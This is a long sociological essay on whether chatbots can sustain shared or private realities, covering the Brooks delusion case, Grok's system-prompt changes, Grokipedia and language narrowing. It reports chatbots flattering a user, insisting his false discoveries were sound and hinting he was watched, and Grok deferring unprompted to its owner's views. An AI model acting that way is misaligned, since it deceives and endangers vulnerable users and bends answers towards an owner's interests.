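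Much of this resembles what Berger and Luckmann call alternation, with ChatGPT, which Brooks called Lawrence, as the guide. Brooks's lack of a diploma was a reason for doubt on the first evening, but it later became a qualification. In Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), he recalls ChatGPT telling him that his background gave him a "unique perspective". When the agencies failed to reply, ChatGPT told him that his findings were too serious and that at least one agency was probably watching him. Brooks told his best friend, Louis, to forget everything and mention it to nobody.

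The separation was never complete, however. Louis and other friends had also become excited, and ChatGPT produced business plans with jobs for them, so Brooks had the beginnings of a group. But his friends knew the mathematics only through him, and none of them could judge it. Louis said he followed developments much as he would a television series.

Brooks also voiced his doubts, asking ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. Berger and Luckmann's principle applies to doubts as well as beliefs, so talking about his doubts should have strengthened them. It apparently did not, because he discussed them only with ChatGPT, which rejected them every time. But he kept asking, which suggests that no single reassurance lasted very long.

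Brooks wanted a qualified person to tell him whether the work was any good. Only one of the people he contacted answered, a mathematician at a US federal agency who asked for proof. The silence from the others bothered him, and he asked ChatGPT once more whether the work might be a hallucination. It insisted that the work was sound. He then described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which he used at his job, and Gemini put the chance that it was true at close to zero. Brooks went back to ChatGPT, which conceded after a long argument.

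This is roughly how Berger and Luckmann would expect such a belief to end. Talking with Lawrence could convince Brooks that he was a great mathematician, but he could not keep believing it while every actual mathematician ignored him. Other causes may have contributed to the belief, though. Brooks was using cannabis, and used more as his stress grew. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and noted that cannabis can cause psychosis. Brooks denies that cannabis played any part, and his therapist did not think he was psychotic.

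Gemini's responses are awkward evidence for both sides of the dispute over convergence. Hill and Freedman later gave excerpts from the conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and had each continue it. Both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation they started. Gemini had corrected him in May because it received the whole story in a single message. The same chatbot could therefore give the common answer to a newcomer and the private one to someone partway through a story. The reporters supplied fewer than 20 messages of context each time, so the private answer did not require weeks of conversation. But those messages came from a conversation that already had a great deal of momentum.

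At about the same time, another man, James, who lives in upstate New York, came to believe that ChatGPT was alive. He spent $900 on a computer that he planned to use to free it from OpenAI, and told his friends only that he was working on a project involving AI. He still believed in the mission that August, when he read about Brooks in the *New York Times* and recognised himself within a few paragraphs. James's belief, which he kept from anyone who might have laughed at it, lasted longer than that of Brooks, who tested his on strangers and lost it in three weeks. Two cases prove little, but the difference is in the direction the theory predicts.

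Both men now moderate the Human Line, an online support group with about 200 members, according to Michigan Public. James values it because members disagree and don't reply instantly. People who had left one reality evidently found it hard to settle back into the ordinary one alone, so Saul's rule may also apply to returning.

People who tell reporters about a delusion have usually stopped believing it, so these beliefs may look more fragile than they are. Another of the group's founders, who goes by Dex, lost his marriage after his wife said she was communicating with spirits through ChatGPT, and he has given up hope of reconnecting with her. No one knows how long such beliefs typically last or how much human company the believers have.

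### How common such conversations are

OpenAI estimates that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis. It reported 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is about 560,000 people. The figure is the best available, but it doesn't quite fit the argument, because it counts people who seem unwell whether or not the chatbot contributed to their condition or agreed with them. It could also miss people who firmly hold a false belief but seem otherwise healthy, as Brooks did to his therapist.

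Many of those 560,000 people would presumably have been ill anyway. More than a million people worldwide develop schizophrenia or a related disorder each year, according to Columbia Magazine, and the researchers it interviewed have no reason to think that chatbot use alone can cause psychosis. They suspect that chatbots affect people who are already close to a breakdown. In an interview with Nautilus, *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026), Osler accepts that the clinical danger is greatest for people with a predisposition but says that everyone is vulnerable in more ordinary ways. She would like to think of herself as kind and empathic, and her chatbot will always tell her that she is, whereas some people who know her might not.

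These numbers are consistent with Matthews's reply that delusional spirals affect a minority of users after very long exchanges. He also cites an internal OpenAI study in which about half of ChatGPT use was people asking questions. He expects such questions, asked with little context, to matter more to society than the rare conversation that lasts for weeks. Gemini's answer to Brooks supports Matthews's view.

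His distinction between a fresh question and a long exchange may not last. In February 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory that carries over from one chat to the next, and switched it on by default. Toner observes that a new chat is then not really new, because it draws on the old ones. The rise in reports of delusional conversations seems to coincide with this feature, but the number of users was also growing and the press had begun to look for cases. If the chatbot draws on months of past chats to answer most people's questions, fewer people will get the answer that a stranger would get.

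### What developers changed, and what advertising might change

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT within days of releasing it, after users complained that it was too flattering. Brooks's conversation about pi began the following month, so the withdrawal had evidently not solved the problem. In August the company announced break reminders for long sessions and better detection of distress, and released GPT-5, which it had designed partly to be less sycophantic. Anthropic said it was training Claude to treat users' theories critically and to express concern when it detected grandiose ideas or shifts in mood.

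Many users disliked the new ChatGPT. Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows* reports that OpenAI promised to make it "warmer and friendlier", and Osler believes that the company quietly made it more sycophantic again. But warmth is different from agreement, and she gives no measurements to show that delusional conversations increased again. The episode does show that some customers want what the safety researchers are trying to remove. By early 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all saying that they had consulted mental health experts about how their chatbots should respond to people in difficulty. Brooks and other plaintiffs had sued OpenAI in November 2025, and Matthews expects this kind of pressure to work.

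Osler doubts that any technical fix can go far enough. A chatbot can look up the capital of France, but not whether she has a presentation tomorrow. If it questioned everything she told it about her life, she would stop using it, so it has to start from what the user says. Companies also have a strong incentive to encourage personal conversations, because these bring people back.

Brady and Finkel apply this commercial argument to politics. In 2009 Facebook began ordering its feed by popularity instead of date. They argue that the company wanted only to hold people's attention, and that polarization was a by-product. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. By February hundreds of millions of people on the free version were seeing them, and within six weeks they were earning more than $100 million at an annual rate. OpenAI says that advertisements do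 not influence the answers. Brady and Finkel think this doesn't address the problem, because even an honest company that depends on attention will drift towards whatever keeps people talking, and contradicting people rarely keeps them talking.

People who hold this view also point out that the chatbots that talked people out of conspiracy theories in experiments were built by researchers to challenge the user, while a company in search of attention would build the opposite. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) gives them some support. In that study, 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with OpenAI's GPT-4o. A version with its safeguards disabled raised belief when instructed to argue for the theory by as much as it lowered belief when instructed to argue against it. The technology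 can evidently move belief in either direction, so its effect depends a good deal on what its owners want from it.

The comparison with social media is weaker than Brady and Finkel suggest, though. By their own account, people learned to post outrage because other users rewarded it with likes and shares. A private chat has no such audience. The chatbot can still flatter users, but that might make them more certain without making them more extreme. OpenAI's safety research lead, Andrea Vallone, told Hill and Freedman that the company wants people to return regularly and not to stay for hours, though flattery would presumably help bring them back too. Business customers still want accuracy. Brady and Finkel's forecast therefore applies best to the free version, and audits of political tailoring can check whether it is coming true.

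### From private delusions to a divided society

Most of the evidence so far concerns harm to individuals, which is separate from damage to a society's consensus. A delusion can end a person's marriage or life without changing what anyone else takes for granted. Brooks told several government agencies that encryption had failed, and they carried on as before. Societies have always included people with delusions, and 0.07 percent of users is a small share even if a chatbot caused every one of their delusions.

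A chatbot does not provide a group like the colony that Berger and Luckmann's lepers needed before a private fantasy could become a reality. Osler says in Nautilus that she does not carry a cult in her pocket but does carry Claude, which describes well how much easier the first step has become. But someone who makes the effort to find a cult also gains companions who will back him up in front of outsiders, whereas a chatbot user gets only the belief. A chatbot also builds on whatever each user brings to it, so there is no particular reason for two users' private realities to match.

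These separate realities may be similar in outline. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* lists three recurring themes that the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and his colleagues found in delusional conversations: a revelation about the nature of reality, a sentient or divine AI, and a romantic attachment to the AI. The Human Line began as a Reddit chat among people who had noticed that their stories were alike, and believers who share a theme could find one another online in the same way.

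The more likely danger involves beliefs that a group already holds. Osler imagines a user who is convinced that an election was stolen and works out with a chatbot how the fraud took place and who was responsible. He needs no new community, because millions of people already agree with him. The chatbot supplies the detail, and the other believers make it respectable. Her own explanation of why chatbots go along with users fits this imagined case poorly. A chatbot has to rely on what a user says about his mother or his divorce, but it can look up an election result. Her argument is strongest for private matters, which a society's consensus never covered, and weaker for the public facts that people need to hold in common.

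A consensus could also erode without any organised rival, because people noticed how many of their neighbours disagreed, as in Berger's account of pluralism. Chatbots could cause this if they gave many ordinary users different accounts of the same public events, and if those users then discovered the differences by talking to one another. Each disagreement might be small. Brady and Finkel fear this outcome, but it requires chatbots to tailor their answers on public questions across a whole population. Cases like Brooks's, however many there are, cannot establish that this is happening.

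Or people might talk to each other less. Berger and Luckmann thought that things people never talk about start to seem less real, and a user who takes his worries to a chatbot may stop mentioning them to anyone else. In an article for a general audience, Osler says isolation comes first, and that people turn to chatbots because nobody around them will share their reality. She would rather repair their social lives than perfect the software. If she is right, the shared world had weakened for these users before they started using a chatbot.

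## The view that whoever trains the chatbot defines reality

Matthews and Williams expect chatbots to spread a common set of facts, while Osler, Brady and Finkel expect them to confirm private or partisan ones. A third group of writers worries mainly about who controls the chatbot. If millions of people get their picture of the world from one source, its owner can change that picture for all of them at once. Berger and Luckmann thought sociologists should ask "Says who?" of any accepted account of reality, as well as what it contains.

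### How a society defends its official reality

People who set up an institution know why they did so, but their children need an explanation. Berger and Luckmann use the term "legitimation" for explaining and justifying institutions, and illustrate it with an imaginary society organised around cousins. A child who learns to call another child "cousin" has learned something about how to treat him. Later the child hears proverbs, such as "He who steals from his cousin gets warts on his hands". The old men of the clan teach him a theory of cousins' rights and duties. This theory rests on an account of the gods and the cosmos in which cousinhood has its proper place.

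The more elaborate explanations need experts, who come to claim final authority over the meaning of what everyone else does. Modern science has gone furthest in this direction. Berger and Luckmann say that ordinary members of a modern society no longer know how its picture of the world is justified, although they still know who the specialists are supposed to be. Someone who gets the same picture from a chatbot may not even know who those specialists are.

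Berger and Luckmann describe two ways of dealing with people who reject the official account. One is therapy, which keeps wavering members from abandoning that account. In their example, an army expects its soldiers to be one another's lovers, and a stubbornly heterosexual man threatens morale. The army needs a theory of what is wrong with him (perhaps demonic possession), a way to diagnose it, and a cure. The cure works best if he feels guilty and comes to accept the diagnosis.

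Nihilation means dismissing rival accounts as not worth taking seriously. For example, the army dismisses its neighbours' objections to its customs as nonsense because it considers those neighbours barbarians. A more ambitious form translates the rival account into one's own terms, as when a theologian concludes that the atheist is really a believer.

Williams hopes that chatbots will patiently answer vaccine sceptics' doubts. This is close to what Berger and Luckmann call therapy, because the chatbot treats a departure from expert opinion as a misunderstanding to clear up. It differs from indoctrination only because the evidence about vaccines supports the experts.

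When accounts of reality compete, Berger and Luckmann think superior force usually counts for more than superior arguments. They add that people may believe an account enforced by the police as sincerely as one they accepted freely, because the powerful also control how children grow up. A chatbot's owner has no police. The owner's influence is more like a teacher's, and it lasts only while people keep asking the chatbot questions.

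### What xAI changed in Grok

The best-documented case is Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. Most of the known changes were to its system prompt, the standing instructions in ordinary language that the model receives before the user's first message. A company can rewrite these instructions in minutes, without training a new model.

On 14 May 2025 somebody altered the prompt for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. IT-Online quotes xAI's statement that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and that nobody had authorised it. xAI began publishing its prompts and, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, promised stricter reviews of changes and round-the-clock monitoring. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February,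 when Grok briefly censored certain sources.

That summer Musk intervened openly. When Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization, he said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's answer then became "low fertility rates", Musk's own view (WVPE, *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk*, 2025). In early July, Grok received new instructions to assume that media viewpoints were biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, 2025). This is a simple form of nihilation, since a chatbot that discounts newspapers in general can more easily dismiss a particular report without addressing it.

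The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that the *New York Times* measured the effects by asking Grok 41 political questions at different times. By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). The changes also led Grok to call itself "MechaHitler" and make extreme and offensive statements, which xAI did not want and later rolled back.

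Grok 4, released the same month, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk’s views* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that the model inferred from the words "What do you think?" that it should agree with xAI or Musk. xAI then instructed it to answer from "independent analysis". If this explanation is correct, Grok deferred to its owner although no one had told it to.

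### Grok as the referee on X

In *Grok is an Epistemic Weapon*, published by Tech Policy Press, Kirschenbaum (2026) calls Grok "an intentional instrument for establishing, maintaining, and manipulating a consensus reality on X". His argument depends less on the views in Grok's answers than on its position in the network. When news breaks, users reply to posts asking Grok whether they are true, sometimes hundreds of times, and it answers in public, where other people can like, repost or dispute the answer. Even an answer that most of them reject takes up part of the discussion.

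In October 2025 Musk announced that Grok would process every post and video on X, more than 100 million a day, to decide what to show each user. Grok also writes an encyclopedia, Grokipedia, which supplies training data for later versions of Grok. One company's model would therefore judge claims, choose who sees them, and write the reference work that people use to check them. Kirschenbaum estimates that X has at least 250 million daily users, a large community but much smaller than a whole society.

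Kirschenbaum's evidence that xAI intends all this is uneven. In November 2025 Grok told users that Musk was a better role model than Jesus and would beat Mike Tyson in a boxing match. Musk said people had tricked it, and the screenshots became a joke. Berger and Luckmann thought ridicule protected an official reality from doubt, but here it worked against the official reality. After the shooting at Bondi Beach, Grok spent several hours crediting an "Edward Crabtree" with disarming a gunman, though Ahmed al-Ahmed had done it. Kirschenbaum lists this among Grok's politically slanted falsehoods, but he doesn't show that anyone at xAI wanted the mistake.

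He also suggests that Musk's notoriety makes Grok a fairly crude tool for shaping beliefs. A diagnostic system in a doctor's office, tuned to suit an insurance company, might shape what patients believe without arousing suspicion.

### An encyclopedia with nobody to appeal to

Musk launched Grokipedia in late 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, which he considers biased. Wikipedia influences more than its own readers because AI companies train models on it and search engines draw on it. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, the Georgetown researcher Renée DiResta compares how the two handle complaints. Anyone who disputes a sentence on Wikipedia can post on the article's talk page, show human editors the evidence, and appeal. The rules on acceptable sources are public. Grokipedia started with 855,279 articles but no human editors or talk pages. Readers could only send suggestions to the chatbot.

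Her own Grokipedia entry falsely stated that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. She reported the error, and the site corrected it about two weeks later.

DiResta also reports an analysis of Grokipedia's sources by Hal Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech. They found that most of Grokipedia copied or lightly paraphrased Wikipedia, and that the two differed mainly on controversial subjects. Of Grokipedia's controversial articles, 85.3 percent cited sources that Wikipedia's editors consider "generally unreliable", compared with 53 percent of Wikipedia's. Nearly 22 percent cited sources that Wikipedia blacklists, compared with 2 percent. Grokipedia rarely cited the most notorious sources. It cited the white nationalist forum Stormfront 42 times among more than 40 million citations, a total inferred from the published percentages.

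These figures measure Grokipedia against Wikipedia's list of reliable sources, which Musk's side rejects. Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder who now criticizes it, says the list reflects a "globalist, academic, secular, progressive" worldview. Each side can therefore dismiss the other's articles because of their sources, without answering their claims. Settling which is more accurate requires checking particular claims. DiResta gives an example that counts against Grokipedia, whose entry on vaccines and autism prominently features people whose papers have been retracted.

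*Grokipedia’s Deafening Silence with Renée DiResta* (Klonick, DiResta and Patja, 2026) presents an investigation by DiResta and Ronald Robertson, which found that Grokipedia had stopped reviewing suggested edits around 24 April. By the following summer, more than 13,000 suggestions were waiting, and Grokipedia had resolved none in three months. As a test, DiResta submitted the uncontroversial fact that SpaceX had gone public, and that stayed in the queue too. The company had not announced the change. Readers lost what little ability they had to challenge the encyclopedia, apparently without anyone setting out to censor them.

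### Can an owner move a model very far?

Sceptics reply that a model's outlook comes mostly from its training text, and that an owner who pushes hard against it will get a broken product or very little change. The events of July 2025 fit this well. So does a study in which the political scientists Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. According to Stanford GSB, more than 10,000 Americans rated the answers, and on 18 of the questions they thought nearly all the models leaned left. Hall writes in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that they rated Grok the most left-wing.

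Grok's conservative users noticed too. On election day in November, PJ Media's *Grok Recommends Voting Democrat When Given Sample Ballots* (2025) complained that Grok had recommended Democrats for every office on a Virginia ballot. The evidence was a handful of screenshots, but the result was odd for a chatbot that Musk supposedly controls.

In March 2026 Musk and xAI promoted a new version, Grok 4.20, as the "non-woke" alternative. In June the *Washington Post* tested the leading models in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026). Grok still gave purely left-leaning answers more often than purely right-leaning ones, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning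 ones. The Decoder suggests that Grok probably leans left because xAI trained it on the same text as its rivals, or even on their output.

An October 2026 test by Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, produced a very different result. Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 American midterm races. It asked about each race three times, with web search on, and told the models not to hedge. When they named a major-party candidate, Grok chose the Republican 92 percent of the time and GPT chose the Democrat 97 percent of the time. The district's partisan lean made only a limited difference. In 67 heavily Republican districts GPT picked the Democrat 57 times, and in 72 heavily Democratic ones Grok picked the Republican 47 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

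*AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) notes that the percentages leave out refusals, and that each model refused more than 300 times in 1,437 attempts. Convovo also tested the models through the companies' developer interfaces. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question, and OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect what ChatGPT users see. Models that disagree about whom to vote for may still agree about the facts.

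Even so, the result weakens the sceptics' reply. An owner who cannot easily change what a model learned in training can still influence the text it receives just before it answers, and Grok's sources may help explain its lean. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39 percent of its answers, and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 percent. When Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. Because the test made both changes at once, it cannot show how much of the lean came from searching. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) adds that the researchers noticed extra, hidden instructions in some of Grok's requests.

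Choosing a chatbot's sources also gives only limited control over its answers. DiResta tried the question-answering tool on Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, and found that it cited almost only conservative media. Yet it told her that the 2020 election had not been stolen, because the Fox News articles it relied on acknowledged this.

The sceptics are therefore mostly right about a model's general outlook, at least up to the summer of 2026, but their case is weaker on particular answers. Musk did not need to make Grok conservative on every subject to change its answer about the biggest threat to the West from misinformation to low fertility, and an owner may care about only a few such answers.

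Governments can be selective in the same way. China's rules for public AI services, in force since August 2023, require them to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that could undermine the state. The Chinese government, unlike Musk, can punish a company that disobeys. When DeepSeek's app became popular abroad in January 2025, users found that it would not discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. But on most political questions DeepSeek has resembled its American rivals, both in Burn-Murdoch's comparison and in the *Post*'s test, where 70 percent of its answers were purely left-leaning. Somebody who never asks about the forbidden subjects might not notice the control. Making a chatbot refuse a question is also easier than making it give a convincing false account, and Berger and Luckmann thought that whatever people stop talking about comes to seem less real.

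### Narrowing that nobody intends

OpenAI presumably never set out to make GPT recommend Democrats in nearly every race. Williams concedes that a common outlook could narrow without anyone intending it. Models learn from people's writing, and other people put the models' output into articles, reference works and their own speech, from which later readers and models learn. In Berger and Luckmann's example, two strangers invent routines, and their children do not know that the routines were invented. Someone who meets a chatbot's phrase in an encyclopedia is in much the same position as the children.

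Part of this loop is already visible. Klonick and DiResta discuss an estimate that other AI systems, mainly ChatGPT and Google's AI mode, have cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times. ChatGPT can therefore repeat a claim that Grokipedia took from the conspiracy site InfoWars, and the claim then looks like something from an encyclopedia. However, the estimate counts all citations, not just those to unreliable entries, and DiResta says many Grokipedia entries are quite solid.

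*Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026), a theoretical paper, collects measurements of how far machine-written language has spread. Kobak and colleagues estimated that chatbots had processed at least 13.5 percent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Liang and colleagues estimated that about 14 percent of the text in United Nations press releases was AI-assisted by the end of that year. Chatbots may also influence how people speak. Yakura and colleagues found that words typical of chatbots had become more common in unscripted talk since ChatGPT appeared, and that brief exposure to a chatbot's vocabulary led people to adopt it.

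Other studies measured similarity directly. Doshi and Hauser found that when writers had access to a chatbot's ideas, raters judged their individual stories more creative, but the stories were also more alike. This helps explain why the narrowing might continue even if everybody disliked it, since each writer gains from the help and the loss appears only when someone compares the stories. Anderson and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT to think of ideas came up with ideas more similar to each other's. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles.

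Most of these experiments lasted a single session or used a limited sample. Liapis and Panagopoulos want to explain how such effects might add up to a change in a whole community's language, a process they call recursive semantic normalization. A model has to generate a phrase, and people have to choose it over the alternatives and use it. The phrase then has to stay in circulation, for example because an institution puts it into a template. It becomes a norm when people start to treat departures from it as mistakes. To attribute the change to machines, a researcher also has to estimate how the language would have changed without them.

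This differs from model collapse, in which a model trained on the output of other models gradually loses the rarer things people say. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that developers can avoid collapse by keeping human text in the training data alongside the synthetic text. Keeping human text would not stop the social process, which could continue even if nobody trained another model, because people would keep learning from one another's machine-assisted writing.

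Small effects could accumulate. If 5 percent of a field's phrasing each year came from one fixed set of machine phrases and stayed in use, the difference between the field's old language and that set would shrink by 5 percent a year, and less than half of it would remain after fourteen years. Models change far more often than every fourteen years, so the actual shift would be less regular. But many people choosing from the same few models would still tend to push the language in the same direction.

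Liapis and Panagopoulos describe their paper as conceptual and use the experiments to illustrate the theory, not prove it. They also point out that changes in vocabulary are the easiest to measure but matter least, and that the most important changes, those in the distinctions people draw, are the hardest to detect. The evidence they collect for narrowing mostly concerns words, style and ideas for particular tasks. It is still conjecture that a society's basic assumptions are narrowing too, and people can write alike while disagreeing about what is true.

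The theory also implies that the owners can exercise power without intending to. A phrase or distinction that no model ever produces cannot spread by this route, so a company's choice of training text would affect what people find easy to say even if the company had no view to promote.

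## The view that a chatbot cannot be a plausibility structure

A company can influence what millions of people read and say without its chatbot being a plausibility structure. Publishers and advertisers have long had this kind of influence. A sceptic can argue, largely from Berger and Luckmann's text, that a chatbot is the wrong kind of thing to be a plausibility structure, however many people use it and whatever answers it gives.

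The argument could be directed against either of two claims. The stronger claim is that a chatbot can be a plausibility structure by itself, so that someone with a chatbot and no human support could go on taking a picture of the world for granted. The weaker claim is that a chatbot can be one part of such a structure, alongside people, as the newspaper was on the commuter train.

### Users who do not form a group

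In Berger and Luckmann's examples, the people who sustain a belief are fellow members of a group. They write that nobody can remain a Muslim outside the umma, the community of Islam, or a Buddhist outside the sangha, the Buddhist community. In their view, a revolutionary also needs comrades who treat his doctrine as true, or he will stop believing it himself. They consider this need much more basic than the practical need to organise a conspiracy.

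Berger and Luckmann's account of childhood explains why one supporter, even a constant one, is not enough. A small boy who spills his soup learns that his mother is angry now, and after a few more spills that she is angry whenever he does it. He then finds that his father, grandmother and older sister object too. The decisive step comes when he concludes that everybody is against spilling soup, himself included, and the rule becomes "One does not spill soup". Berger and Luckmann use the term "generalized other" for this sense of what people in general expect. It makes the child's identity stable, because he expects the same attitude from whomever he meets next. A chatbot can repeat a claim as often as the mother does, but no other people take part in a private chat, so the user cannot tell from it whether everybody agrees.

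The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes groups from sets of people who merely share a trait, such as brown hair. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024), he argues that joining a group means acquiring tacit knowledge, which members pick up by taking part and cannot fully write down. His test is an imitation game, in which a judge questions someone who may be pretending to belong. Someone can pretend to have brown hair just by lying, but would find it hard to pass as a physicist if the judge were one.

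By this test, ChatGPT's users are mostly a set rather than a group, because someone who had never opened it could pass as a user after reading a short description. Programmers who direct AI agents all day may have enough tacit knowledge to count as a group, but they are an occupation, not a society.

One reply is that strangers on a train are not much of a community either, yet Berger and Luckmann thought they helped maintain the commuter's sense of reality. But Collins includes office workers among the groups in his diagram of society. The commuters already share a way of life, and on the train each of them sees the others living it.

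A more promising reply is that chatbot users do not need to become a group, because they already belong to a society and the chatbot draws its answers from it. Hepp and Couldry (2023) point out in *Necessary Entanglements* that assistants such as Siri and Alexa answer from enormous amounts of material that people put online, and that automatic translation relies on earlier human translations. On this account, a chatbot user is indirectly in touch with a great many other people. He still cannot see them agree, though. If their agreement is what supports his belief, they are the plausibility structure and the chatbot connects him to it.

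### Conversation without a face

Berger and Luckmann rank face-to-face meetings above every other kind of contact because people give each other more evidence about themselves in person. They imagine a salesman who takes a European buyer for a jovial type and plans a night out with him. The buyer turns out to be a self-righteous moralist who despises Americans, especially American salesmen, so the salesman has to change his plans. He could have kept his mistaken idea much longer if they had only exchanged letters. Even a friend's assurances of friendship are easier to dismiss in a letter than in person.

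A chatbot answers in seconds, so an exchange with it has some of the give and take of conversation that letters lack. But a letter comes from a person whom the reader may have met and may meet again. In Berger and Luckmann's theory, substitutes for meeting in person lose their force unless real meetings renew them, and no one can meet a chatbot in person.

The newspaper on the train is the obvious counterexample, because reading it assured the commuter that he was in the real world, although he had presumably never met anyone who wrote it. Couldry and Hepp (2016), in *The Mediated Construction of Reality*, go further and reject the ranking of face-to-face communication above other kinds. Carrigan (2017), in *The causal powers of media*, quotes their complaint that Berger and Luckmann treated everyday life as face to face and technology as a supplement. They think this has hardly been true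 since the invention of writing, and that it makes no sense now that so much daily communication goes through phones and platforms. People also mix face-to-face and mediated communication, as when they check messages while talking to somebody or show each other pictures mid-conversation.

In their later article, Hepp and Couldry say that the 1966 book contains almost nothing about media. They cite a passage that treats interest in Cape Kennedy, the American rocket launch site, as a private choice for one's leisure time. They overlook the commuter's newspaper, which does more for him than fill his spare time, but their general complaint is fair because the newspaper gets only a few sentences in a long book.

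Their term "deep mediatization" means that media now run through every part of social life, an idea that gives the weaker claim considerable support. A couple who disagree at dinner about when a war began may ask a chatbot, read out the answer and go on talking, so that the answer becomes part of a face-to-face conversation. But Carrigan argues that if media shape all interaction, it becomes hard to work out what any particular medium contributes.

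The argument supports the strong claim less well. Showing that people combine media with talk does not show that media could maintain a world without talk, and most of Couldry and Hepp's examples involve at least two people. Their basic unit of analysis, the figuration, also consists of people. Lundby, in a review also titled *The Mediated Construction of Reality*, quotes their definition of a figuration as a more or less stable interaction of individuals that produces a certain kind of social meaning.

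### A partner that nobody can disappoint

Berger and Luckmann's doubter smiles at himself because he knows the others would smile at him. A chatbot can produce a mocking sentence if he asks for one, but he loses nothing by it. The chatbot will not tell his colleagues or leave him out of the next dinner, and he can delete the chat. He also does not have to worry about hurting it, whereas a Catholic who stops believing may worry about hurting his mother by telling her.

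The best reply is Berger and Luckmann's own point that a confessor or a psychoanalyst has authority because of his recognised standing. He is not supposed to laugh at the person in front of him or repeat what he hears, so his authority must come from something other than the threat of ridicule. A chatbot might acquire similar authority if enough people treated its answers as final. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'AI Snake Oil' author sees chatbots evolving into a 'truth oracle'*, cites a Pew survey in which 10 percent of Americans already used chatbots in this way.

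A confessor is backed by a church and an analyst by a profession. Berger and Luckmann mention that analysts must undergo analysis themselves, which commits them to the profession's view of people before they apply it to anyone else. Their patients can find out roughly what entitles them to be believed. It is harder to say what would entitle a chatbot to be believed. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, compares the ways people judge more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots present a new problem. People may still grant chatbots authority, and a sociologist of knowledge asks only whether they do.

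Some users also seem to feel that they can let a chatbot down. James, who planned to free ChatGPT from OpenAI, evidently thought he owed it something. For people like him, a chatbot comes close to being a significant other, and the objection is much weaker. But such people are probably a small minority, and a society's consensus depends more on how other people react to what somebody says in public. A chatbot could affect that only indirectly, by changing what people find ridiculous.

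### Lessons from a replaceable teacher

Berger and Luckmann call the socialization of early childhood primary and all later socialization secondary. A child cannot choose his parents, depends on them emotionally, and takes in their world as the only one there is. Later he learns particular skills and outlooks from people whose job is to teach them, and he need not love these people as he loves his mother. Another teacher could teach him the same arithmetic, and he can put it out of his mind when he leaves the classroom.

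What people learn in secondary socialization is easier to undo. A man who changes jobs may soon take going to the office without a tie for granted, but he would need something like a religious conversion to go without clothes. Berger and Luckmann add that it makes sense to die as a man, but hardly as an assistant manager in the ladies' hosiery department.

A chatbot looks like an extreme case of the replaceable teacher. Another company's model could give much the same lesson, and a user can close the program more easily than a pupil can leave school. What he learns from it should therefore be shallow, meaning that he wouldn't stake his identity on it. But most of a modern society's consensus was always shallow in this way. People learn about vaccines, foreign wars and the age of the universe from teachers and newspapers, and they rely on these facts even though few would stake their identity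 on them. Schools still help to hold a common world together by teaching such facts.

Secondary learning can also go deeper if teachers work at it. Berger and Luckmann say a teacher has to "bring home" a lesson by making it vivid, relevant and interesting, which means connecting it to the world the pupil already knows. A chatbot can do this for each user separately, with examples from their own town or job. Institutions that need real commitment have to do more, and ordinary use of a chatbot involves nothing comparable to their methods. A music student attaches himself to a maestro, and American seminaries sent their most promising students to Rome for a while because becoming a priest still seemed natural there.

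The objection might fail for children who grow up with chatbots. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told a conference in the autumn of 2026 that his children, who are in elementary school, may never experience chatbots' false answers as adults have. According to Lichtenberg, Narayanan compared this to Wikipedia, which people once distrusted and later treated as much more authoritative. Children with no memory of chatbots' early mistakes would resemble the second generation in Berger and Luckmann's account of how institutions begin.

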